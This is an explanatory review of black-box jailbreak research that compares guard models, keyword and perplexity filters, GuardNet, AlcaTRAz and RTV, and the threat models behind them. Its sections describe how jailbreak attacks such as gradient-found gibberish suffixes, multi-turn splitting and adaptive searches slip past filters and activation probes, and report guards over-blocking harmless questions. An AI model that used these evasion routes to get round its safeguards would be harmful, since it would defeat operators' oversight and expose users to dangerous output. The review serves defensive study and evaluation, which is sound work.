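# What a guard model knows: threat models and prompt analysis in black-box jailbreak research

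## Guard models, input filters and the meaning of a black-box attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something its safety training should make it refuse, such as working instructions for a weapon. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker types into the system as any user would and tries to get around the restrictions on its output. Researchers usually summarize a jailbreak method by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which it obtained a harmful answer.

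Many papers measure a jailbreak method's success rate against a chatbot model alone, but the chatbots people use often have filters around the model. A method that succeeds nine times in ten against the model alone may do far worse or no worse once the filters are in place, depending on what input the filters receive and what they do with it.

### The path of a request

The company that runs a chatbot, its operator, writes a system prompt before any user types a message. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes this prompt as a fixed block of instructions, hidden from the user, that sets the chatbot's persona, permissions and rules.

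An input filter is any check on the prompt before the chatbot answers, from a list of forbidden words to a second language model. A guard model is a separate model that judges whether a prompt or an answer should be blocked. If the input filter passes the request, software joins it to the system prompt and sends both to the target model, the one that the attacker wants to answer. The target model has its own safety training and may still refuse. But it reads the system prompt and the user's message as a single stream of text, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that nothing in the model reliably separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. An operator's rule in the system prompt therefore competes with whatever the user has written. Finally, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

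Microsoft's Azure service, which rents OpenAI's models to firms, works roughly this way. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the service runs both the prompt and the answer through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels. Another classifier, with a yes-or-no output, checks for jailbreak attempts. The firm's software receives an error if a filter blocks the prompt, or a label marking the answer as blocked if a filter blocks the answer, and the firm decides what to show its own users.

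According to Microsoft's documentation, when the Azure content filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and only an error message inside the response reveals this. A tester who does not check for that message could record a successful attack on a filter that never ran. Customers can also configure the filters for prompts and for answers, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, and the jailbreak check on user prompts is on by default. Because these settings can vary, "tested on Azure" does not identify a particular defence.

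### Black-box for whom?

A threat model describes what the attacker and defender each want, know and can do. Jailbreak papers usually describe the attacker in more detail, and the key term in that description is "black-box". A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A white-box attacker can also inspect the model's weights, internal activations and gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output). NIST also uses "black-box" for adversaries who can only query a trained model.

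The term "black-box" does not specify what an attacker knows about the defence. Ahmed and colleagues describe their black-box attacker in a fairly careful table. The attacker has no access to the weights, cannot fine-tune the model, works through the ordinary user interface, can send unlimited queries, and does not know the system prompt but may infer it by probing. The attacker may also plant text in documents that the chatbot retrieves, because the paper is about prompt injection, a related attack in which hostile text gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The table does not mention filters, and the paper states only in its discussion of limitations that the attacker knows nothing about the deployed defence. This is a large assumption, and "black-box" does not imply it, since an attacker with no access to a model's weights may still know which filter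 protects it.

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), applies the terms "black-box" and "white-box" to both attackers and defenders. In the survey, a black-box defender has access only to the target model's inputs and outputs, and can filter or modify either. A white-box defender can also fine-tune the model or monitor its internal representations while it runs.

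A firm that builds a homework helper on a rented model is a black-box defender in this sense. It can add its own filters to the model's inputs and outputs, but it cannot inspect activations or retrain the model. The model's developer can do both. An attacker therefore has the same black-box access to the homework helper as to the developer's own chatbot, but may face very different defences.

Access also depends on which model is being discussed. The homework firm might run an open-weight guard model on its own machines and be able to inspect every parameter, but be unable to inspect the target model. Calling the firm a black-box defender describes its access to the target, not how much it knows about its guard or about attacks.

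### What counts as success

In an experiment, a judge decides whether the target model's answer was harmful. The judge is a person or, more often, another language model, which grades answers for the researchers and plays no part in the defence. Unlike a guard, the judge is given the attacker's goal. Xu and colleagues compare the answer with the original harmful request rather than the jailbreak prompt, because the attack may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A guard receives only the changed wording and has to infer the goal from it.

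The same attack can have a different attack success rate (ASR) depending on the judge's standard. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of chatbot guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm and detail, and counted only a 5 as success. Other judges accept any harmful content. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that this looser standard systematically inflates success rates, because elaborate jailbreaks often produce unpleasant answers that stray from what the attacker asked for.

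Against the bare model, success takes one condition: the judge finds the answer harmful. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the defended system as a nested function, Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt, the inner filter checks the input and the outer one checks the output. An attack on this system succeeds only if three things hold for the same attempt:

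1. The input filter passes the prompt.
2. The output filter passes the answer.
3. The judge finds that the answer fulfils the harmful goal.

Besides the ASR, researchers often report a pass rate, the share of attack samples that no filter flagged, whether or not the answer was harmful. These two numbers don't determine the defended ASR, which depends on how often the same attempt both passes the filters and gets a harmful answer. Suppose an attack gets harmful answers from the bare model for 40 goals out of 100, and the filters flag 70 of the 100 attempts, for a pass rate of 30%. The defended ASR is 30% if all 30 unflagged attempts were among the 40 that worked, and zero if the filters flagged all 40 that worked. There is little reason to expect the overlap to be random, since Xin and colleagues observed that some of the more advanced attacks got past filters but worked less often on the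 model behind them.

Wang and colleagues report both rates for a range of guards, and the two can differ widely. In one test, they sent 315 harmful prompts in Bengali to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. With no guard, 4.4% succeeded. With Meta's Llama Guard as an input filter, 95.2% of the prompts got past the guard, and 4.4% still succeeded. A reader who saw only the ASR with the guard in place might credit the guard with a strong defence, but it made no measurable difference. Most of the prompts failed because the target model refused or answered too poorly to earn a 5.

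Wang and colleagues calculate the pass rate differently for input and output guards. For input guards, they count every attack prompt that the guard let through. For the three guard models they ran on outputs, they count only harmful answers that got through, so the pass rate equals the ASR in every test. Comparing pass rates directly between the two types therefore makes output guards look better than they are.

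A guard's false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, and even a low rate can disrupt many legitimate requests. The layered defence of Ahmed and colleagues stopped 88.7% of injection attacks in their test and wrongly blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless customer-service questions. Their test set held 284 attacks and 224 harmless prompts, a much higher proportion of attacks than in ordinary traffic. If one request in a thousand were an attack, the same rates applied to 100,000 requests would stop 89 attacks and interfere with about 4,800 harmless questions, so fewer than one intervention in fifty would involve an attack.

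An attack success rate (ASR) alone does not capture any of this. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 of them evaluated attacks only by ASR. They also note that a defence's score is easy to game, since a system that always returns safe but useless responses will look robust.

### Keyword matching

The simplest input filter is a blocklist, which rejects any prompt that contains a word from a list of forbidden words. Pattern rules are a little more flexible. A regular expression, or regex, describes a set of strings, so one rule can cover several spellings or endings of a word. A proximity rule fires when two words occur close together, so the filter can ignore either word on its own.

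Ahmed and colleagues use rules of both kinds as the first step of their defence. The software converts unusual characters, spacing and common encodings to a standard form, then compares the text with a library of phrases typical of known attacks. Depending on the level of confidence in the match, the filter blocks the prompt, replaces the suspicious passage with a neutral placeholder, or lets the prompt through with a warning attached for the output filter. This step took a median of 2.1 milliseconds, compared with 18.4 for the small trained classifier that runs next.

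Fixed rules are fast and easy to inspect. When a rule blocks a prompt, an engineer can find the rule, see which words triggered it and change it. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) adds a security argument for keeping the first check simple. A guard that is itself a language model may follow instructions in the attacker's text, whereas fixed rules cannot.

The words in a request are poor evidence of its purpose. For example, a blocklist containing "bomb" would stop the request "How do I make a lavender bath bomb for my sister's birthday?" So would a proximity rule that matches "make" near "bomb", though such a rule is presumably meant to be more precise. An engineer can add an exception for bath bombs, but will need another when a student asks how to make a timeline of Second World War bomb disposal units.

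Missing a harmful request is worse for safety than blocking a harmless one. People can describe almost any goal in ordinary vocabulary, and a filter that only compares strings cannot detect a harmful request that contains none of the listed words. Adding words to catch these requests also blocks more harmless ones, such as questions about bath bombs.

Corll tested 75 hand-written patterns covering ten categories of attack, again for prompt injection and not for jailbreaks. Their precision was 99.2%, so nearly everything they flagged was an attack, but their recall, the share of attacks flagged, was only 14.1%. The test set had 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts, so the rules caught about 35 attacks and missed more than 200. (35 correct catches cannot give a precision of exactly 99.2%, so that figure may come from a larger run, but the recall matters more here.) Such rules recognize little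 beyond known templates, and rewording the attacks weakens them further. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) attributes drops of 15 and 25 percentage points, in two categories of attack, to a regex filter failing to match paraphrased attacks.

Precision depends on which harmless prompts the tester chose and on whether the rules look for attack phrases or alarming topics, so the high figure is no reassurance about bath bombs either. Rules that look for attack phrases can flag a security manual that quotes an attack, because it contains the same phrases. Trained detectors, which learn from labelled examples, share this problem. On 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quoted or discussed attacks, the small classifier that Corll had trained raised a false alarm on 51.9%, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 21.3%. Xin and colleagues likewise found that learned filters flagged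 harmless prompts containing words such as "bomb", including one that asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved over recent decades. Replacing a word list with a model reduces the dependence on surface wording but does not remove it.

### How researchers classify guards

Keyword rules are one point in a fairly large space of designs. Wang and colleagues lay that space out along six dimensions:

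| Dimension | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Stage | Before the target model processes the prompt, while it is working, or after it has answered |
| Technique | Fixed rules; a trained classifier or statistical measure; a language model that assesses the text |
| Level of analysis | Single words or tokens (the word pieces that models process); a whole prompt or answer; a whole conversation |
| Treatment of the prompt | Analysis of the prompt as it stands, or of an altered version |
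| Access needed | Black-box or white-box access to the target model |
| Explanation | Whether the guard gives an interpretable reason for its decision |

A blocklist on incoming prompts is at the simple end of nearly every row. A perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, also works before the target model answers, but it uses a statistic instead of rules. A guard that uses the target model's gradients works during processing and needs white-box access, so the firm with the rented model cannot use it, however well it performs in a benchmark.

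Other surveys classify defences differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) orders them by stage alone and includes changes to the model itself. Its stages are, in order, safety training, input guards, input modification, intervention during inference, output refinement and output guards. The same product can fall into different categories. Xu and colleagues list Llama Guard among input filters, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* calls it an output guard, and Wang and colleagues tested it in both positions. A paper that reports an attack "against Llama Guard" has to specify where the guard was placed and which text it received.

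The six dimensions also omit what a guard's builders knew about attacks. They record what access the guard needs to the target model, but not which written policy the builders gave it, which examples they trained it on, or whether those examples resembled the attack in the test. Two guards with identical entries in every row of the table can differ in all three.

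## What a guard can know: three published threat models

The defender's knowledge covers what a guard receives when it judges a request and what its developers had when they built the guard. Papers usually state what the guard receives, but often only the description of the experiments shows what the developers had.

The information available to a guard depends largely on who runs it. A filter seller offers a stand-alone guard that other firms call from their own software. An application builder, such as the firm with the homework helper, rents a model and builds a product around it. A model developer trains the target model and runs it on its own machines.

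### Who has which information

The table lists what each defender can obtain. A particular guard may use much less of it.

| Information | Filter seller | Application builder | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier turns | If the customer sends them | Yes | In its own chatbot, yes; otherwise what the application sends |
| Account history | Rarely | For its own users | For its own chatbot's users; patchy for rented models |
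| System prompt | If the customer sends it | Yes, as its author | Yes |
| Target's answer | If the customer sends it | Yes | Yes |
| Target's activations | No | No | Yes |
| Usage policy | Its own general policy | Its own rules and the developer's published terms | Its own policy; the builder's rules only as the system prompt gives them |
| Samples of normal traffic | Public datasets and what customers share | Its own users' requests | Requests from many applications, where contracts allow |
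| Known attacks | Published ones and those aimed at its customers | Published ones and those in its own logs | Published ones, its own tests and its own traffic |

A filter seller sees only what the customer's software sends. Microsoft sells a filter called Prompt Shields, which accepts two fields, the user's prompt and a list of documents for the chatbot to read. It returns a true-or-false flag for the prompt and another for each document. The request has no field for the system prompt, the target's answer or the user's identity. If a user types "Now do the same for step three", the filter gets no record of the other steps unless the customer includes the conversation in the prompt field. This gap matters because some attacks, as Wang and colleagues describe, split a harmful question into milder ones and spread them over several turns.

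A guard run by the application builder can use both the conversation and the system prompt, because the builder's own software assembles them. The builder also knows what its product is for. A question about nerve agents is out of place in a homework helper for eight-year-olds but may be routine in a tool for toxicologists. A filter seller that applies one general policy to all its customers will struggle to treat the two cases differently.

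Only the developer, or a builder that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, has the target's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Reading them can take very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a simple probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model uses several orders of magnitude less compute than a small separate classifier.

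The developer of a rented model can see less account history than the builder whose application uses it. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for builders, says that attaching a stable identifier for each end user is "recommended but not required". Without these identifiers, all of an application's users look like one customer to OpenAI. Some business customers also have zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems that work under those terms judge each interaction individually, although some serious risks may show only across several. In August 2026, OpenAI was previewing a system to detect such risks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had instead required 30 days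 of retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

Samples of normal traffic matter because most trained guards produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the guard flags a prompt. Builders usually run the guard on harmless prompts and pick a threshold that flags, say, 1% of them. That rate holds for similar prompts but may not hold for others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set the threshold of a detector that reads activations to flag 1% of 805 general instructions. At the same threshold, the detector blocked 26 of 100 harmless prompts from a jailbreak benchmark, written as counterparts to harmful ones. A builder's own product logs are a better sample than any public dataset, provided someone checks which requests were harmless.

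### Intentions and future attacks

None of the three defenders observes the user's intention. A parent and someone who wants to make a toxic gas could both ask, "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" A guard can only estimate the intention from the wording, the earlier turns and the account's history, though more information should improve the estimate. Benchmarks tend to hide this difficulty because researchers label every prompt as harmful or harmless when they build the test.

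A guard's builders have examples of past attacks but not of the next one, while an attacker may read the paper that describes the guard, send trial prompts and change whatever fails. A high detection rate on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that the guard will detect new ones. Researchers can test a guard somewhat more realistically by leaving a whole type of attack out of the training data, or by using an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence. The papers on GuardNet, AlcaTRAz and RTV, three recent defences, differ a good deal on both points.

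### GuardNet: a graph of the prompt

*GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) describes an input filter that a filter vendor could run. The paper assumes that the filter receives each user query in plain text but never the system prompt or the target model's output probabilities. The attacker can send unlimited queries to the whole system as a black box, but cannot inspect the target model or the filter. The attacker wants either forbidden content or the text of the system prompt.

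These assumptions fit poorly with the paper's definition of a jailbreak, which is a query that, when joined to the system prompt, leads the model to break a rule of the deployment. Whether that happens depends on the system prompt and the model, and GuardNet has access to neither. The same query might be harmless in one application and expose confidential instructions in another. GuardNet can instead learn how attack queries tend to differ from ordinary ones. The threat model also includes attacks carried out over a dialogue, but the filter takes one query at a time.

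The filter works in four steps:

1. **Encoding.** Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, turns each token of the query into a vector that reflects its context. It also yields attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model drew on each token when it processed each of the others.
2. **Building the graph.** Every token becomes a node. The software links each token to its neighbours, to as many as 32 tokens with the highest attention weights, and to the words that a grammar parser connects with it. In "Summarize the report that the auditors, after months of delay, finally sent", the parser links "report" to "sent", although eight words separate them.
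3. **Scoring the prompt.** A graph neural network updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors linked to it. After two rounds, it averages all the vectors and converts the average into a probability that the query is an attack. If the probability is below a threshold, the query goes to the target unchanged.
4. **Masking tokens.** If the probability is above the threshold, another network scores every token separately. The software replaces the suspicious tokens with a neutral placeholder and sends the remaining text to the target.

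The links let the networks use relations between distant parts of a query, which a word list or a scan of neighbouring words would miss. To train the token network, Forough and colleagues compared each clean prompt with its attacked version and labelled every token that differed as adversarial.

GuardNet's evaluation uses three datasets. Two combine short sentences with an attack that extracts the system prompt, one using sentences from financial news and the other from film reviews. The third comes from a program that mutates known jailbreak templates. The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. On the mutated templates, GuardNet scored 99.8%, against 66.4% for TextDefense, an earlier detector that measures how unevenly a text's words influence a model's output. On the system-prompt attacks, GuardNet scored 94.8% with financial sentences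 and 98.9% with film reviews.

GuardNet caught every attack in the financial test, but its false alarms made up 5.6% of the test prompts. The reported precision and recall imply that about half of those prompts were clean, so the false positive rate was around 11%. Masking was also imprecise on the mutated templates, where more than a third of the tokens that GuardNet marked as adversarial were not.

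The paper reports no attack success rate. Forough and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, to generate the attacks, but did not report how it responded to the masked versions. This is a larger omission for GuardNet than for a filter that blocks queries, because GuardNet still passes flagged queries to the target in altered form. Some masked attacks may still work, and some harmless questions masked by mistake may no longer make sense.

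The tests use fixed attacks. In each round of cross-validation, GuardNet was trained on about four-fifths of a dataset and tested on the remaining fifth, which came from the same attack method. Forough and colleagues also trained it on financial sentences and tested it on film reviews, and then the reverse, with F1 scores of 95.5% and 99.0%, but the attack method stayed the same. Labelled examples of the attack being tested were probably the defender's most valuable resource, yet the threat model does not list them. It does allow an attacker to query the defended system without limit and learn from the answers, but the experiments do not include such an attacker.

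### AlcaTRAz: rewriting every prompt

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) also works on the text of the prompt alone. It inserts punctuation into every prompt and sends the result to the target model, without trying to decide whether the prompt is an attack. Reš, Kaška and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks depend on precise wording or structure, which small changes can break, while an ordinary question usually remains clear with a few stray marks. The method needs no weights, activations or output probabilities, so a filter seller or an application builder could use it.

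A rule specifies positions as fractions of the prompt's length, so the same rule fits prompts of any size. At each position it inserts punctuation before a token, after it or on both sides, leaving the words intact. In the paper's example, a five-word question gains three exclamation marks at the start, a bracket and a quotation mark around its verb, and three more marks before the question mark. A budget limits the insertions to 60% of the prompt's length in tokens.

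Reš and colleagues found their rule by genetic programming, a search method modelled on natural selection. They began with 50 random rules and applied each one to 230 training prompts. A target model answered the altered prompts, and a judge, the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on how fully it met the harmful goal. Rules with lower total scores ranked higher, with a small penalty for the length they added. The program kept the two best rules, produced new ones by exchanging parts between good rules and making random changes, and repeated the cycle for 105 generations, which took about 1.2 million calls to the target model. The ranking did not directly reward useful answers to harmless questions; the length limits were supposed to protect those.

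In use, the defence has access only to the prompt text, but its builders also needed a model to query, a judge, and working examples of attacks. The 230 training prompts were ten harmful requests, each in its original form and in 22 versions produced by different jailbreak methods. The evaluation used other requests but the same 22 methods, so it does not show how well the rule would work against a new type of attack.

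The paper distinguishes three attackers by what they know about the defence. A defence-unaware attacker prepares jailbreaks against the bare model. A defence-aware attacker knows that something alters the prompts but doesn't know the rule for altering them. A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can optimize an attack with it in place. All three could have the same black-box access to the target model.

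The main experiment tested 33 open-weight models on 1,120 harmful requests, each in its original form and in 22 attacked versions. Compared with no defence, AlcaTRAz lowered the judge's average score from 6.65 to 4.48 out of 10, and the share of answers that scored 8 or more from 49.8% to 26.9%. To see whether the defence also made answers to harmless requests worse, Reš and colleagues gave the same models 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora and had the judge score how well they were answered. The average fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35, but short factual questions are probably an easy case. Stray punctuation could do more damage to computer code, which the experiment did not include.

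| Defence | Answers to harmful requests (lower is safer) | Answers to ordinary questions (higher is more useful) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM, which drops random tokens | 5.52 | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization, a system prompt that puts safety first | 5.98 | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 1.10 |

Llama Guard was by far the safest but almost useless, since a score of 1.10 means that hardly any ordinary questions were answered. Reš and colleagues warn that their thresholds or implementation may have caused this, and a configuration fault seems more likely than a guard that rejects nearly every Quora question. The comparison with RA-LLM, which also alters the prompt, is more informative. Even there, Reš and colleagues did not test the same amount of random punctuation, so the advantage may come mostly from the punctuation itself rather than the search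 that placed it. The same judge guided the search and graded the final test, so the rule may be partly fitted to that judge's quirks.

These results apply only to the defence-unaware attacker. Reš and colleagues ran fixed attacks, did not test a defence-aware attacker as a separate case, and explicitly claim no robustness against a rule-aware one. The rule always alters a given prompt in the same way, so anyone who has it can work out exactly what the target will receive, and the paper prints the learned rule as a diagram. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. The attack that held up best already optimizes its text by random search, and its median score with AlcaTRAz in place was still 8.

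### RTV: outliers among hidden states

GuardNet and AlcaTRAz would work in front of any chatbot. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), a detector from Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), needs white-box access to the target model. It is one of a growing number of white-box detectors. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), for example, also derives a jailbreak score from a model's activations during a single pass over the prompt.

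A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Derya and Sunar assume a defender who can read these vectors at every layer but does not retrain the model. The defender also has a small set of harmless prompts and a small set of plainly harmful ones, but no jailbreak prompts.

They built the detector for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, and calibrated it on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. At layers 18, 25 and 32, they averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is the model's refusal direction at that layer. Arditi and colleagues had shown that pushing a model's hidden states along this direction makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing the direction stops it from refusing harmful ones. They also found that some jailbreaks work by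 suppressing this direction.

For a new prompt, RTV takes the last five tokens at each of the three layers and calculates how closely each hidden state lines up with the refusal direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call the prompt's fingerprint. In their plots, harmless and harmful prompts fall on opposite sides of zero, while prompts from a suffix attack, which appends an optimized string to a harmful request, lie in a narrow band between them. (The plots show harmless prompts as positive, the reverse of what the definition implies, but flipping all the signs would not affect the detector.)

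RTV then measures how unusual the fingerprint is. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, a standard tool for finding outliers:

d(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) ]

Here f(x) is the fingerprint of prompt x, and μ is the average fingerprint of a reference group. Σ is the group's covariance matrix, which records how much each of the 15 numbers varies and which vary together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the multiplication produces a single number. If each fingerprint had only one number, the formula would reduce to the number of standard deviations from the average.

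With several measurements, the distance also accounts for how they usually vary together. Suppose two of the 15 numbers have a correlation of 0.9 among harmless prompts, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A prompt with both numbers one standard deviation above average has a distance of about 1.0. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is about 4.5, because the combination is very rare even though neither number is unusual alone. This suits RTV because a jailbreak may look normal at one layer but odd when that layer is compared with another.

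RTV calculates a prompt's distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group and keeps the smaller of the two. It flags the prompt if that distance exceeds a threshold, which Derya and Sunar set so that 95% of the calibration prompts fall below it. A plainly harmful request usually passes because it resembles the harmful group. RTV leaves such requests to the target's own safety training and is meant to catch only prompts that resemble neither group, so it is not a content filter on its own.

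RTV flagged all 164 prompts from the suffix attack when its threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate, and 133 of them (81%) at 1%. Derya and Sunar had designed that attack and studied its fingerprints before they settled on the detector's design. They therefore used some jailbreak examples to choose what the detector measures, although they used none to calibrate it.

The other attack types are a better test of generality. Derya and Sunar ran 50 prompts of each of nine types through RTV without recalibrating it, again at a 5% false positive rate. RTV flagged every prompt in five types, including requests in Zulu and encoded requests. It did much worse on semantic jailbreaks, which are written in fluent ordinary language. It caught 72% of the prompts that a genetic search assembles from readable text, and 58% of those that an attacking language model rewrites over several rounds. The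 hidden states for these rewritten prompts look much like those for harmless ones, and Derya and Sunar suggest that detectors may also need to analyse the prompt's meaning.

Unlike the other two papers, *Revisiting JBShield* includes an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. This attacker has the target's weights and gradients, the refusal directions, the choice of layers and tokens, the averages and covariances, and the threshold. Derya and Sunar tried two versions of the attack on 100 harmful requests each, with up to 600 optimization steps per request. The better version succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the same kind of attack needs against a weaker detector. The attacker could usually get the model to comply, but the changes that suppressed refusal also moved the fingerprint away from the harmless average.

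This attacker has much more access and knowledge than anyone who types into a commercial chatbot, but may only append a string to a fixed request. Derya and Sunar did not give the same knowledge to an attacker who writes fluent prompts, and RTV missed 42% of such prompts even when the attacker knew nothing about it. So 7% is not an upper limit on what a fully informed attacker could achieve. That figure also comes from a single model. The harmless prompts for calibration and testing came from the same public dataset of instructions, and the 5% false positive rate may not hold elsewhere, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found a rate of 26% on an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts.

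Their experiments also show how badly this kind of detector can fail against an informed attacker. The detector was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden state at one layer and compares it with a threshold. On Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training, the probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed then searched for fluent prompts that would get past it, and it blocked none of 300. RTV combines more measurements and may well be harder to evade, but neither team tested it against that kind of search.

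On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, the same type of probe blocked more attacked prompts, 48 of 100. However, the attack had succeeded against the undefended model for only one of those 48 requests, so the probe was mostly blocking prompts that would have failed anyway.

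## Perplexity filters and the measurement of unusual text

RTV looks for outliers among a model's hidden states, while an older group of filters measures how far a prompt's text departs from ordinary writing. These older filters were the first widely studied alternative to keyword filters, and researchers built them to counter a particular attack.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a suffix attack that uses an open-weight model's gradients to find a string of tokens that stops the model from refusing. The strings are a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, yet many of them also worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. A blocklist is little use because the attack can keep producing new strings. But a person can tell at a glance that the text is abnormal, and perplexity provides a way to measure that abnormality.

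### How to calculate perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it as:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

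The formula averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, negates the average and exponentiates the result. If a three-token text has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text's wording is, which has little to do with its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, but adding one letter to make "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

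### The filters of 2023

Alon and Kamfonas used GCG to produce 1,407 attack prompts from 67 harmful requests, and measured the prompts' perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All scored above 200 except those that still ended in GCG's starting placeholder, a row of exclamation marks.

Any perplexity threshold low enough to catch the attack suffixes would also block some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts scored for comparison. Short phrases, code, mathematics, misspellings and text in other languages could score high, in some cases ten times higher than the attacks.

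Many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were very short, whereas a GCG prompt has to contain a complete request and a suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas added prompt length as a second measurement. They trained a classifier made of decision trees on perplexity and length. In the test, it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks, and the reported scores imply only about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. But all the suffixes came from one program with its default settings, so the classifier may have learned little more than the typical length of a GCG prompt.

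*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) addressed a different weakness. Perplexity is an average, so a long stretch of ordinary text dilutes a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000 and the text before it has a perplexity of 100. The whole prompt scores 1,000 if the preceding text is also 20 tokens long, but only about 158 if it is 180 tokens long.

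They addressed this by dividing the prompt into windows of ten tokens, scoring each one, and flagging the prompt if any window exceeded the threshold. Another paper, *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, describes a detector that marks individual improbable tokens and takes their neighbours into account. Considering the neighbours helps because a rare surname or a typo is usually an isolated surprise, while a GCG suffix is a run of improbable tokens.

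Jain and colleagues set their thresholds at the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. On five open-weight models, the whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of GCG prompts and flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions. The windowed filter let through no GCG prompts but flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions. Each target model computed the perplexity of its own input, and the results depended heavily on the model. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of ordinary instructions with one model and 16% with another.

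Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting one harmless request in ten would be untenable. They suggested that an operator could instead pass flagged prompts to another defence, such as a model that paraphrases them, so that a false alarm would inconvenience the user less.

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and tried to keep perplexity low. The attack program had trouble doing this while also defeating the model's safety training. In the main experiment, by the time about 20% of its prompts passed the windowed filter, the attack was no more effective than the plain request. With the best variant, 32% passed. They attributed the difficulty partly to the weak search methods then available, and left open whether better ones would change the result.

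Google DeepMind later tested a perplexity filter against prompt injections hidden in emails. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter detected 75% of attacks made of random-looking tokens on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, at a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on harmless emails. The false positive rate would probably be higher for a coding assistant because, as the paper notes, code, web addresses and mathematics naturally raise perplexity.

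Even a detection rate of 75% may give little protection. In a separate test on Gemini 2.0, the same type of attack had a success rate of 97.8% with a perplexity filter in place, although nobody had adapted it to the filter. This is probably because the researchers generated several attack texts and reported the success rate of the best one. If a filter stops three out of four texts, the fourth can still work almost every time.

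### The filter as a rule for comparing attacks

When researchers compare attacks on a model with no filter, they judge methods that produce gibberish by the same standard as methods that produce fluent English, even though a filter that takes little compute might stop only the gibberish. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes a filter part of the threat model. An attack succeeds only if its prompt passes the filter and gets a harmful answer. Research on image classifiers has long used a similar rule, which limits how much an attacker may change each image.

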